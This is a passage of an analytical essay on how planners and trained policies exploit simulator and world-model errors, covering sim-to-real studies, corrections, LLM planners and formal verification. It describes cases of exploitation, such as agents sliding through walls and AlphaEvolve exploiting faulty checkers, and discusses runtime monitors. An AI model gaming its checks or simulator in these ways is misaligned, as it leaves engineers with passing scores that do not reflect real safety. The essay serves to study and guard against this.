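Penalties don't correct the model's errors. RENEW, the method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues that the maze example comes from, tries to correct them with human judgement. An annotator sees two short simulated sequences and says which is more realistic. The wording of the question matters because an annotator asked which sequence does better at the task may well prefer the one that passes through the wall, which reaches the goal sooner. Training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

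Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence $\sigma$. The probability that an annotator prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is then modelled as

$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to bumping into it. The formula predicts only a 10% chance that the annotator will find the bump more realistic. If the annotator does, training raises the model's probability for the bump.

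A label of this kind carries little information because it only shows which of two guesses is better, while a recorded move gives the model the whole next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models on small puzzles using only labels, and estimate that about a million labels matched 1,000 recorded moves. The comparison is rough, because on a sliding-tile puzzle the million labels gave a much smaller error (0.01) than the recorded moves (0.66).

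RENEW needs far fewer labels because it starts from a trained model and asks mostly about situations where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of moves that the maze models predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before | Labels on random situations | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
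| 20 by 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the questions well can also keep new labels from making the model worse. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, labels on random situations made the trained model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it. But in two continuous-motion tasks, random questions worked better than RENEW under the setting that had been best on the puzzles. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that disagreement is a less reliable sign of error in those tasks.

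These results do not show that RENEW stops exploitation. The table gives the accuracy of single moves, not the success of plans. In a 10 by 10 maze with four possible moves from each cell, an error rate of 2.8% leaves up to 11 wrong moves, and one of them may be enough for a shortcut. Also, in all the experiments, a program that knew the true outcome and never made a mistake supplied the labels, rather than a person.

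People would probably catch the crude errors that the method targets. Someone who watches a cup stand upright after a shove at 2 metres per second is likely to object. The wrong distances on Wall would be much harder to spot, since each predicted image looked normal. RENEW would also tend to miss such errors, because it asks about cases where the ensemble's models disagree. Asking about the plans that a planner ranks highest might catch some of them, since exploits end up among those plans.

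### Checking in a second simulator

Another option is to run the search in one simulator and test the winning plans in another. This works to the extent that the two have different errors. The can rarely flies out of the basket in MuJoCo as it does in PhysX, so a check in MuJoCo would expose most plans that relied on this happening. But a movement that needs more power than the robot's battery can supply would probably pass in both engines. If the engineers enter the same wrong mass into both, the two will share that error as well.

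In the earlier example of a pass-or-fail check, 95 good plans and 999 bad ones passed. Suppose a second simulator passes 95% of those good plans and an illustrative 20% of the bad ones. About 90 good and 200 bad plans remain. The second check removes about four-fifths of the bad plans, but a plan that passes both checks has only a 31% chance of being good. If the two simulators' errors were independent, that chance would be 90%.

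A second simulator also takes a lot of work to maintain. Morgenstein and colleagues explain that measurements used to tune one simulator may not carry over exactly to another, so teams tend to settle on a single "validation sim" that they have compared carefully with the real robot. A second, poorly tuned simulator would reject good plans along with bad ones.

Their own approach uses two simulators, but in a different way. They first train a walking policy in IsaacLab with a simplified robot that has no joint friction, no delays and no limits on its motors' torque or speed. At the same time, another network learns to predict the robot's next pose. They then train a new policy in MuJoCo, with a detailed model of the robot, and reward it for reproducing the predicted poses. The new policy ran on the company's humanoid robot, Apollo, without further training.

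This second round of training should remove exploits that depend on the unrealistic motors, because the new policy has to produce the same walk with realistic ones. But the retraining is also a new search that can exploit MuJoCo's own errors, so MuJoCo can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

A second simulator can stop being an independent check even if nobody trains in it. Suppose engineers test the best plan from the first simulator in the second, see the plan fail, change the search and try again. If every plan they test exploits errors in the first simulator and has a 20% chance of passing the second, the chance that at least one passes is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten.

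## Real-world trials and how well simulation predicts them

A trial on a physical robot can expose an error that every available simulator shares, but such trials are slow and wear out the hardware, so many projects can run only a few dozen. Researchers can use the results to steer a search away from the simulator's errors and to judge how far to trust simulated scores for plans that have not been tried on the robot.

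### Learning where a simulator is accurate

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, optimized the gait of a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 controlled all the motors. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

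Because only two parameters varied, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits scored well in simulation and very badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand. The simulator was therefore accurate for plenty of good gaits, but the simulated score alone gave no basis for choosing them over gaits that failed on the robot. Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to slipping feet and to fast, unstable gaits, in which small errors grow.

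Their remedy, the transferability approach, is to learn where the simulator is accurate:

1. Try a few gaits on the robot and measure how far each real path differs from the simulated one.
2. Use these measurements to predict the mismatch for every other gait, based on three features of its simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Evolve gaits for both a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch.
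4. Every 20 generations, try the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, and update the predictions.
5. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the highest simulated score among those with a good enough predicted match.

The predicted mismatch for a new gait is a weighted average of the mismatches measured for tested gaits, with more weight on those similar to the new one. Suppose a new gait is at distance 1 from a tested gait with a mismatch of 10, and at distance 3 from one with a mismatch of 50. If the weights are 1 and 1/3, the predicted mismatch is 20.

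Predicting the mismatch between simulation and reality may be easier than predicting the real score. Predicting how far a robot will walk takes something close to a full physical model of its legs, which a few trials can't provide, but a simple rule may be enough to recognize an unreliable simulation. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so rejecting simulations in which the robot's centre rises above a set height would catch many bad predictions.

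With about ten robot trials per run, the chosen gaits covered nearly the same distance in simulation and reality. They also went significantly farther on the robot than the gaits from any other method in the comparison. Those methods included optimizing directly on the robot, with 20 trials, and adjusting the best simulated gait in ten steps on the robot. The adjustment helped but still gave much worse results. A journal paper by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux describes the method in full and reports similar results from a second experiment, based on a T-shaped maze.

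Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the gait problem was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. The method also gives up some performance because it avoids any gait that the simulator predicts badly, including gaits that work better in reality. The best possible gaits in simulation and on the robot each covered about 1,500 mm, and the method found neither of them.

A learned model predicts the mismatch, so evolution can favour gaits whose mismatch the model underestimates. Repeated real-world trials during the search limit this, because they test gaits from the current population. They also catch errors that an ensemble would miss because all its models share them. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later argued that simulators should provide a confidence estimate with each predicted score, so that searches can avoid badly simulated behaviour.

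### Agents that slid along walls

Trials can also measure whether a simulator ranks finished policies correctly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory containing obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They ran nine navigation policies in both the laboratory and the simulator. Each policy received camera images and the direction and distance of its goal, and succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

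The Habitat simulator hosted a public competition run entirely in simulation. With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

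The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated agent drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Policies trained by large-scale reinforcement learning had learned to slide around obstacles and take shortcuts through places where no robot could go, so some of their routes were shorter than the shortest legal route.

Kadian and colleagues then turned sliding off and adjusted other simulator settings. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5.

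These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. By a standard approximation, a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from −0.55 to 0.75, and 0.844 with one from 0.41 to 0.97. The 0.844 figure is also probably too optimistic for new policies, since Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that made it high. The sliding itself is better evidence of exploitation, because it is easy to see and the real robot can't do it.

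A low correlation between simulated and real results doesn't always mean that an optimizer exploited simulator errors. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision networks for robots. Results on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, while results in simulations that copied the real set-up had a correlation of 0.895. The benchmark may have ranked the networks accurately for its own tasks, but the real robots performed different tasks.

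### Correcting a simulated success rate

Even a perfect ranking doesn't tell an engineer how often the best policy will work. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate this by combining many simulated runs with a few matched trials. In a matched trial, the same policy attempts the same task from the same starting position on the robot and in the simulator. The estimate is

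$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i),$$

where the first term is the average score in $N$ simulated runs, and the second is the average difference between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ in $n$ matched trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 30 matched trials, it succeeds 27 times in simulation and 21 times on the robot. The average difference is $(21-27)/30 = -0.20$, and adding this to the simulated 90% gives a corrected estimate of 70% for the robot's success rate.

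The robot's results alone also give 70%, since 21 of 30 trials succeeded. The two estimates agree because the simulated success rate was the same on the 30 matched cases as on the other 1,000. If the matched cases had been easier, with 29 simulated successes and 23 real ones, the robot's results alone would give 77%. The corrected estimate would still be 70%, because it adjusts for the higher simulated success rate on those cases.

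The uncertainty depends mainly on how consistent the differences are. The square of the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the difference between matched scores and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated scores. More simulation reduces only the second term, which is already tiny in the example.

The first term depends on which cases succeeded, not just on the totals of 27 and 21. If all 21 real successes were among the 27 simulated ones, the estimate has a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The 30 real trials alone would give about 16, so adding the simulator improves precision about as much as nine extra robot trials would. If the robot instead succeeded in the three cases where the simulation failed, and failed in nine where it succeeded, the estimate is still 70%, but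 its margin grows to about 22 points, wider than with the real trials alone.

Simulation can therefore help only if the difference varies less than the real scores do. Writing $\sigma_Y$ for the standard deviation of the real scores and $\rho$ for the correlation between matched scores, this means

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_Y}.$$

If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5.

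Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used two policies, one that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and a general-purpose policy called π0. Each test used 60 matched trials and gave partial credit for attempts that completed part of the task.

| Policy | Correlation in matched trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Robot trials saved |
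|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the second row, the simulator's average for the matched cases was almost exactly right (0.820, compared with 0.825 on the robot), but using the simulator saved only about a fifth of the trials because it was often wrong about individual cases. In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded on the robot, so there was little variation to predict.

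To get even these correlations, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real trial. A single simulated run is a poor match for a real one because a policy with random elements can succeed once and fail the next time from nearly the same position.

They calculated their confidence ranges with a method valid for small samples instead of the approximation above. A related technique, control variates, weights the simulated results by their measured correlation with the real ones. In some of their tests, the ranges from control variates contained the true average less often than claimed, and adding simulated runs could make this worse.

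The correction also assumes that the matched cases and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. The robot handled about 120 objects, while the extra simulations used over 2,000 objects from another collection. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on objects from the other collection, which suggests that the second collection was harder. The corrected estimate would be about 0.78, although π0 scored 0.825 on the robot. If the real objects are more typical, the correction makes the estimate worse.

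### Choosing between the simulator and the robot

A single search can also alternate between real and simulated trials. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr and colleagues, 2024) describes each plan by a list of parameters $\theta$ and models both the plan's real score and the simulator's error in predicting that score as Gaussian processes. Under this model, plans with similar parameters tend to have similar scores and errors, so each trial also reduces uncertainty about plans with nearby parameters.

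The search improves one plan step by step:

1. Run the simulator on the plan that would best reduce the uncertainty about which small change improves the *real* score.
2. Switch to the robot once further simulation would reduce this uncertainty too little.
3. Change the plan as soon as the model predicts a real improvement with high enough probability.
4. Go back to the simulator for the next change.

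He and colleagues include a small example with one parameter. The real score is $\sin(2\pi\theta)$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.25$, and the simulator adds an error of $0.4\cos(2\pi\theta)$. The search starts at $\theta = 0.6$. From there down to 0.25, the simulated and real scores both improve as $\theta$ falls, so the algorithm can choose the direction from simulation and makes its first changes without using the robot. Below 0.25, the real score gets worse but the simulated score keeps rising until $\theta$ reaches about 0.19, so only real trials can show that the search should stop at 0.25.

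Stopping at 0.19 would lose little here, because the real score there is still 0.93 out of 1. Real simulator errors can be much less regular. He and colleagues report that their method substantially reduced the time needed on a physical robot arm, which learned to move a pendulum along a set path while balancing it. In artificial tests with up to 52 parameters, the method also needed fewer real trials than the methods they compared it with.

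The trust-region method for engineering designs tests every change with the more accurate source, but this search doesn't, so its guarantee of improvement depends on the Gaussian-process model. The user must supply reasonable assumptions about how large the simulator's error is and how gradually it changes. A sudden error, such as the overflow in Feldt's brake simulation, violates the assumption of gradual change.

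### Robot policies tested in generated video

Most of these methods use physics engines, which people have to set up for every new scene. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video generator instead. The team trained the Veo 2 model further on robot recordings and had it predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement.

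Researchers tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The success rates predicted from generated videos ranked the versions accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates, but they were too low. The correlation doesn't show this, because subtracting 20 points from every prediction would leave it unchanged.

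The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and the metric is the average violation across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator swaps the last two. Their violations are 0, 10 and 10 percentage points, for an average of 6.7. Swapping two policies of nearly equal quality therefore adds very little to the average.

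The team also edited the scenes to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth, then recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the videos correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and distracting toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it comes from only a few conditions. All the policies did badly when the task involved an unfamiliar object, which made them harder to tell apart. Altogether, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

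They used the same system to look for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes with hazards such as sharp objects. Some of the unsafe actions in the videos also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with a real robot. In a search for failures, a simulator error that creates a false danger wastes a robot trial, but the trial exposes the mistake. It is worse when an error hides a real danger, because nobody has a reason to run a trial that would reveal it.

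### When a high correlation stops applying

The policies in the Veo evaluation had learned from human demonstrations on real robots and had not been trained to score well in the video model. The policy in *X2Real* (2026) also learned from real demonstrations and no simulated data. In the paper's general manipulation tasks, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between results in a learned simulator and a real-world ranking of eight general-purpose policies.

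These results strongly support using the simulator to compare policies developed outside it, but they are much weaker evidence about policies that an optimizer has selected for high simulated scores. In the earlier example, a bug affects 1 plan in 1,000. A correlation test on eight randomly drawn policies has a 99.2% chance of including none that trigger the bug, but a search through 10,000 random plans will almost certainly return one that exploits it. The simulator can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 in the published test and still be useless for that search.

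The correlation can also fall without any rare bug, because optimization makes the candidates more alike. This probably happened in Tian and colleagues' planner. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and are unrelated to real success. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is 0.98. If a search then discards the weak candidates, and the remaining success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.51, although the simulator is as accurate as before.

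The correlation between simulated and real results can vary a lot even when no optimizer is searching for plans. In *X2Real*, the correlation for success rates falls from 0.96 to 0.74 when all tasks are included. On the task of putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded 100% of the time on the robot and 80% in simulation, but its movements differed between the two. Similar success rates are weaker evidence of an accurate simulator if the movements don't match. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that when the same policies were tested in its own simulator and in another called PolaRiS, the average correlation with real results differed by more than 0.59.

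That comparison may have put PolaRiS at a disadvantage, because its correlation with real-world results improves when policies first receive a little training on its simulated data. So training in a simulator doesn't necessarily make it a worse test. A policy that copies simulated demonstrations can get used to the simulator's images without being rewarded for exploiting its errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares five policies across several simulators, treats the choice between testing policies directly and adapting them first as an open question.

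Choosing among saved versions of a policy by their simulated scores involves more selection than testing a fixed policy, but less than training against the score. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) suggests doing this to decide which versions to test on a robot. In one task, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. With only a few versions to choose from, there is little opportunity to exploit simulator errors, and a real trial follows. But each version had only 16 to 27 test episodes. With 20 episodes, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the top version may have scored highest by chance.

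Repeatedly changing a policy to raise its simulated score is riskier. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn such gains into improvement in the real world. Its evaluation uses many automatically generated scenes, so a policy can't do well by fitting a few. Using many scenes doesn't protect against an error that occurs in all of them, such as walls that agents can slide along.

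The paired-trial correction has the same limit. A correction of −20 points measured on one policy doesn't apply to its successor, whose extra successes in simulation may come from a new exploit. If the first policy scored 90% in simulation and the second scores 98%, subtracting 20 points from both suggests an improvement from 70% to 78%, but the second policy's real success rate could be lower than the first's. Engineers need new matched trials with the second policy to find out. If they repeat this for many policies and keep the one with the best corrected estimate, they need to test that policy again, because the optimizer's curse applies to corrected estimates too.

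## Checking an AI planner's output in a simulator

Suppose a language model writes control programs for a warehouse robot that carries plastic totes from shelves to a packing table. Engineers run each program in a simulator, and it passes if the tote reaches the table within 60 seconds without a collision. The simulator has one error, which nobody knows about. It treats the tote as fixed to the robot, but a real tote slides off if the robot turns too fast. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a turn radius of 1 metre, the tote slides at speeds above about 1.7 metres per second. How reliably a pass predicts success on the real robot depends on how the engineers got the program.

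### One program from a planner that never saw the simulator

In the simplest case, the model writes one program from a description of the robot and the task, and the engineers run it once in the simulator. If the program turns at 1 metre per second, the simulator's error makes no difference and the pass is correct. Because no search has favoured programs that benefit from the simulator's errors, a pass is as reliable as the simulator usually is for this planner's programs. The engineers can estimate that reliability with paired trials.

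They need to measure this separately for each planner. *Memphis* (2026), a case study in building a simulated task from an AI agent's real attempt, proves a version of the simulation lemma for such agents, in which each error is weighted by how often the agent runs into it. A planner that tends to write fast turns would run into the tote error more often than a cautious one, so good results with the cautious planner are weak evidence about the faster one.

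Some simulators are so unreliable that passing a plan is almost no evidence that it will work, even when no optimizer has searched for plans that pass. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on ALFWorld and SciWorld, two text-based games about household tasks and science experiments. They had a language model simulate each game by writing the reply to every command, then replayed the agent's commands in the real game.

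| Game | Simulator | Success in the simulator | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Language model with a plain prompt | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Language model with a plain prompt | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

Trace2Env, the paper's own system, gives the language model notes compiled from recorded games and keeps track of the game's state. In both games, the worse simulator reported more successes.

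In one ALFWorld episode, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the real game doesn't support. The plainly prompted simulator reported success, and the agent continued from a state that the real game never reached. Trace2Env left the box where it was, and the agent recovered by using the valid command, "move".

The 3% exaggerates how badly the agent would do in practice, because a replay doesn't let it react. When it played the real ALFWorld from the start, it succeeded 93% of the time. A control program that never checks the robot's sensors is more like the replay. (The agent did see simulated replies as it went along, so its plans weren't completely independent of the simulator, but nobody selected the best of several attempts.)

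A passing result also applies only to the kinds of request that the engineers tested. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI agents that call software tools, in which GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models often picked the right tool but entered values in the user's language when the software expected English. A warehouse planner could make the same mistake with shelf names.

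To confirm that a program belongs in this first case, a reviewer needs a copy of it saved before its first run and a count of runs from the simulator's own log. The count is needed because a language model that can call the simulator as a tool may have tried 500 programs before submitting one. The reviewer should also find out whether the simulator's code or bug reports were already public when the developer trained the model.

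### The best of many programs

Now the engineers ask for 200 programs, run them all in the simulator and keep the fastest one that passes. Fast turns save time, so that program is probably one of the few that turn at 2 metres per second, and it will drop the tote in reality. Many of the other 199 might have worked. The chosen program's result shows only that at least one of the 200 could pass in the simulator.

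*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret. An agent generated several candidate sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent played the most promising set. With more candidates, the predicted gain in territory grew, but the real gain didn't.

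The main difficulty was that the simulator lacked the other players' orders. A language model trained on game records predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when it had everyone's orders, but only 21% when it had just the agent's. Its comparisons between candidates were also unreliable. When Ni and colleagues swapped the agent's orders for others that led to the same board, this model still predicted different boards in 60% of cases. An agent that picks the candidate with the best prediction is then choosing partly on the basis of differences that don't exist. Extra candidates did help when the simulator had everyone's orders. A warehouse simulator could have the same weakness if other robots and workers use the aisles.

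This study uses the language model as the simulator, so its results provide little evidence about how language models behave as planners. The programs that language models propose may vary much less than independent draws. If 200 programs are variations on four ideas, the search is smaller than one over 200 independent programs, but sampling more variations will not remove a mistake common to all four ideas.

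The reviewer needs the total number of programs, including those in abandoned batches, along with every score and the rule for picking the winner. Engineers can then try the winner on the robot alongside a few programs drawn at random from those that passed. If the random ones work and the winner fails, the selection probably caused the problem. If they all fail, the simulator is wrong about ordinary programs too.

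### A program revised after each failure

In the third case, the planner gets a message after each simulated failure and revises its program. The first draft takes 71 seconds, so the planner is told it was 11 seconds too slow. It responds reasonably to each message, shortening the route and then raising the turning speed from 1.4 to 2 metres per second, and the tenth draft passes in 58 seconds.

The error messages cover only failures that the simulator can represent. This simulator reports collisions but not falling totes, so the planner fixes collisions but gets no feedback that would make it slow down to keep a tote from falling. A pass shows that the planner could find a plan this simulator accepts, given enough error messages.

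If engineers let a planner keep revising a program that has already passed in simulation, for example to save a few more seconds, it could replace a working program with one that fails while its score keeps improving. The clearest evidence of this with a language model comes from mathematics, where AlphaEvolve repeatedly revised programs based on their scores and exploited faults in several of its checkers. For physical plans, the closest evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who studied a planner that isn't a language model. On 61 problems in the Wall task and 21 in Cube, they could compare a plan that worked with a later plan that failed. In every case, the failing plan scored better in the world model.

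For this case, the reviewer needs every draft and the message that followed it. The most useful entry is the change that turned a fail into a pass, which here was the faster turn. The reviewer can then check whether the simulator models what happens to a tote in a fast turn, which is much easier than auditing the whole simulator.

Engineers can also hide some warehouse layouts from the planner and use them for a final test. This would catch a program that works only in one aisle, but the totes are bolted down in the hidden layouts too. A second simulator would catch that error if its totes can slide, as long as the planner doesn't receive its results.

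### A planner trained on simulated scores

A developer might also train the language model itself with reinforcement learning on scores from 100,000 simulated deliveries. If fast turns earned more reward, the model's first program for a new warehouse may already specify turns at 2 metres per second. The engineers run one program once, as in the first case, and it passes. Their log contains only one attempt because the search happened during training.

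If the engineers check the program in the same simulator the developer used for training, a pass mainly shows that the training worked. The reviewer needs to know which simulators and versions the developer used, what they have in common with the checking simulator, how many scored runs the model had, and what the reward was.

The most informative record is the planner's success rate in both the simulator and the real environment, before and after training. If simulated success rises by 30 points and real success by 5, much of the improvement in the simulator does not carry over to the real environment. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses this design for a robot policy, measuring success in a learned world model and in a reference simulator before and after 200 training steps in the world model.

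Training in an imperfect simulator can still help. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on office tasks while another language model simulated the office software and judged the results. They then tested the trained model in the real benchmark environment.

| Training | Success on tasks with two applications | With three applications |
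|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues think the simulator helped because its messages were more detailed. For example, it could say that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, while the real environment returned a short, fixed error. The result is good evidence that simulated rewards don't always mislead. But the training lasted only 64 steps, and the comparison doesn't include the simulated scores, so it can't show whether they were starting to diverge from the real ones.

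Ni and colleagues trained a small language model to copy the agent's orders from successful Diplomacy games, then tested it in the real game. The model did worse when the training games were simulated. With 1,000 training games, it succeeded 47.5% of the time if the games were real and 43.0% if they were simulated. With 2,000, the figures were 54.0% and 47.5%. Some of the simulated successes were probably false, since plans made in this simulator often failed in the real game.

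There is little direct evidence on language-model planners. Long and colleagues measured both scores for the same plans but didn't train the planner on the simulated ones. Li and colleagues did train on simulated scores, but only briefly. *EnvSimBench* (2026) argues that researchers had never systematically measured how accurately language models simulate environments, although agents trained in an inaccurate simulation learn from false rewards. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a recurring failure called "hallucination drift", in which the agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies stop matching any real environment. These are good reasons to expect exploitation during longer training, but they don't show how large the gap between the scores becomes.

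### Proving a plan safe in a world model

Instead of testing a program in a simulator, engineers could try to prove that it is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI systems in general. Their approach needs:

- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects mathematically, such as "the tote never leaves the robot before the table"
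- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A test run covers one layout and one starting position, while a proof covers every situation in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Test runs in randomized conditions are at level 3, and strong guarantees start at level 8.

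A proof also stays valid no matter how many programs the planner tried first, even if only one in 10,000 has a proof. But the search can still exploit errors in the world model or gaps in the specification. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the optimizer gains nothing by optimizing further.

The tote example shows the weakness of formal verification. If totes can't fall in the model, it is easy to prove that the tote never falls at any speed. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the general objection that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half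 of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software verification would leave the other 80%.

Dickson adds that someone has to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. He expects verification to keep making cars and drones safer, but doesn't expect proofs that they will never crash.

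A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. Narrower specifications would help in the warehouse too. Engineers don't need to model totes to prove that a program never commands a turn above 1 metre per second. They can then run a few trials on the robot to find out whether totes stay in place at that speed.

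Dalrymple and colleagues address model error in two ways. The first is to use a world model that returns a range of outcomes instead of a single prediction. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Similarly, if engineers know only that the tote's friction coefficient is between 0.2 and 0.5, the proof has to hold across that range. This limits the robot to 1.4 metres per second on a turn of 1 metre radius, so a program that takes the turn at 2 metres per second cannot be proved safe. However, the range helps only if the model includes sliding, and domain randomization has the same limitation.

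The second part is monitoring. In their self-driving car example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold during the drive. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which has fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. In the warehouse, a camera could compare the tote's position with the prediction and stop the robot when the tote shifts by a centimetre, even if nobody had anticipated that it could slide.

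A monitor of this kind would probably have caught the failing plans on the Wall task early, because the agent moved twice as far per action as the model predicted. The monitor wouldn't help if the tote went over the edge on the first turn, before the robot could stop.

Even with a proof, the risk from model error builds up over a long plan, as it does for predicted scores. If the world model's chance of error, $\varepsilon$, is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, a proof covering $n = 1{,}000$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least about 90%, according to Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. That limit on $\varepsilon$ has to be right for the plan being checked, not just for ordinary programs.

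Later work has continued the argument on both sides. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several but says many papers claim too much for it. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits are fundamental and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This means no known method solves every case quickly, though many practical cases may be easy.

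*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, with measured errors and a way to detect and correct deviations. It describes a research goal, though it cites early results on parts of the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates.

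### Would a stronger planner exploit more errors?

A more capable planner might find rarer errors. It could read the simulator's code, run its own experiments and notice that simulated totes never move. But it might also know that real totes slide, write a program that is fast enough without sharp turns, and tell the engineers about the error.

An argument by Dalrymple and colleagues gives some support to the second view. They reason that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. That seems plausible, but a planner may succeed partly by reacting to events as they happen. Its knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect or turn into a better simulator.

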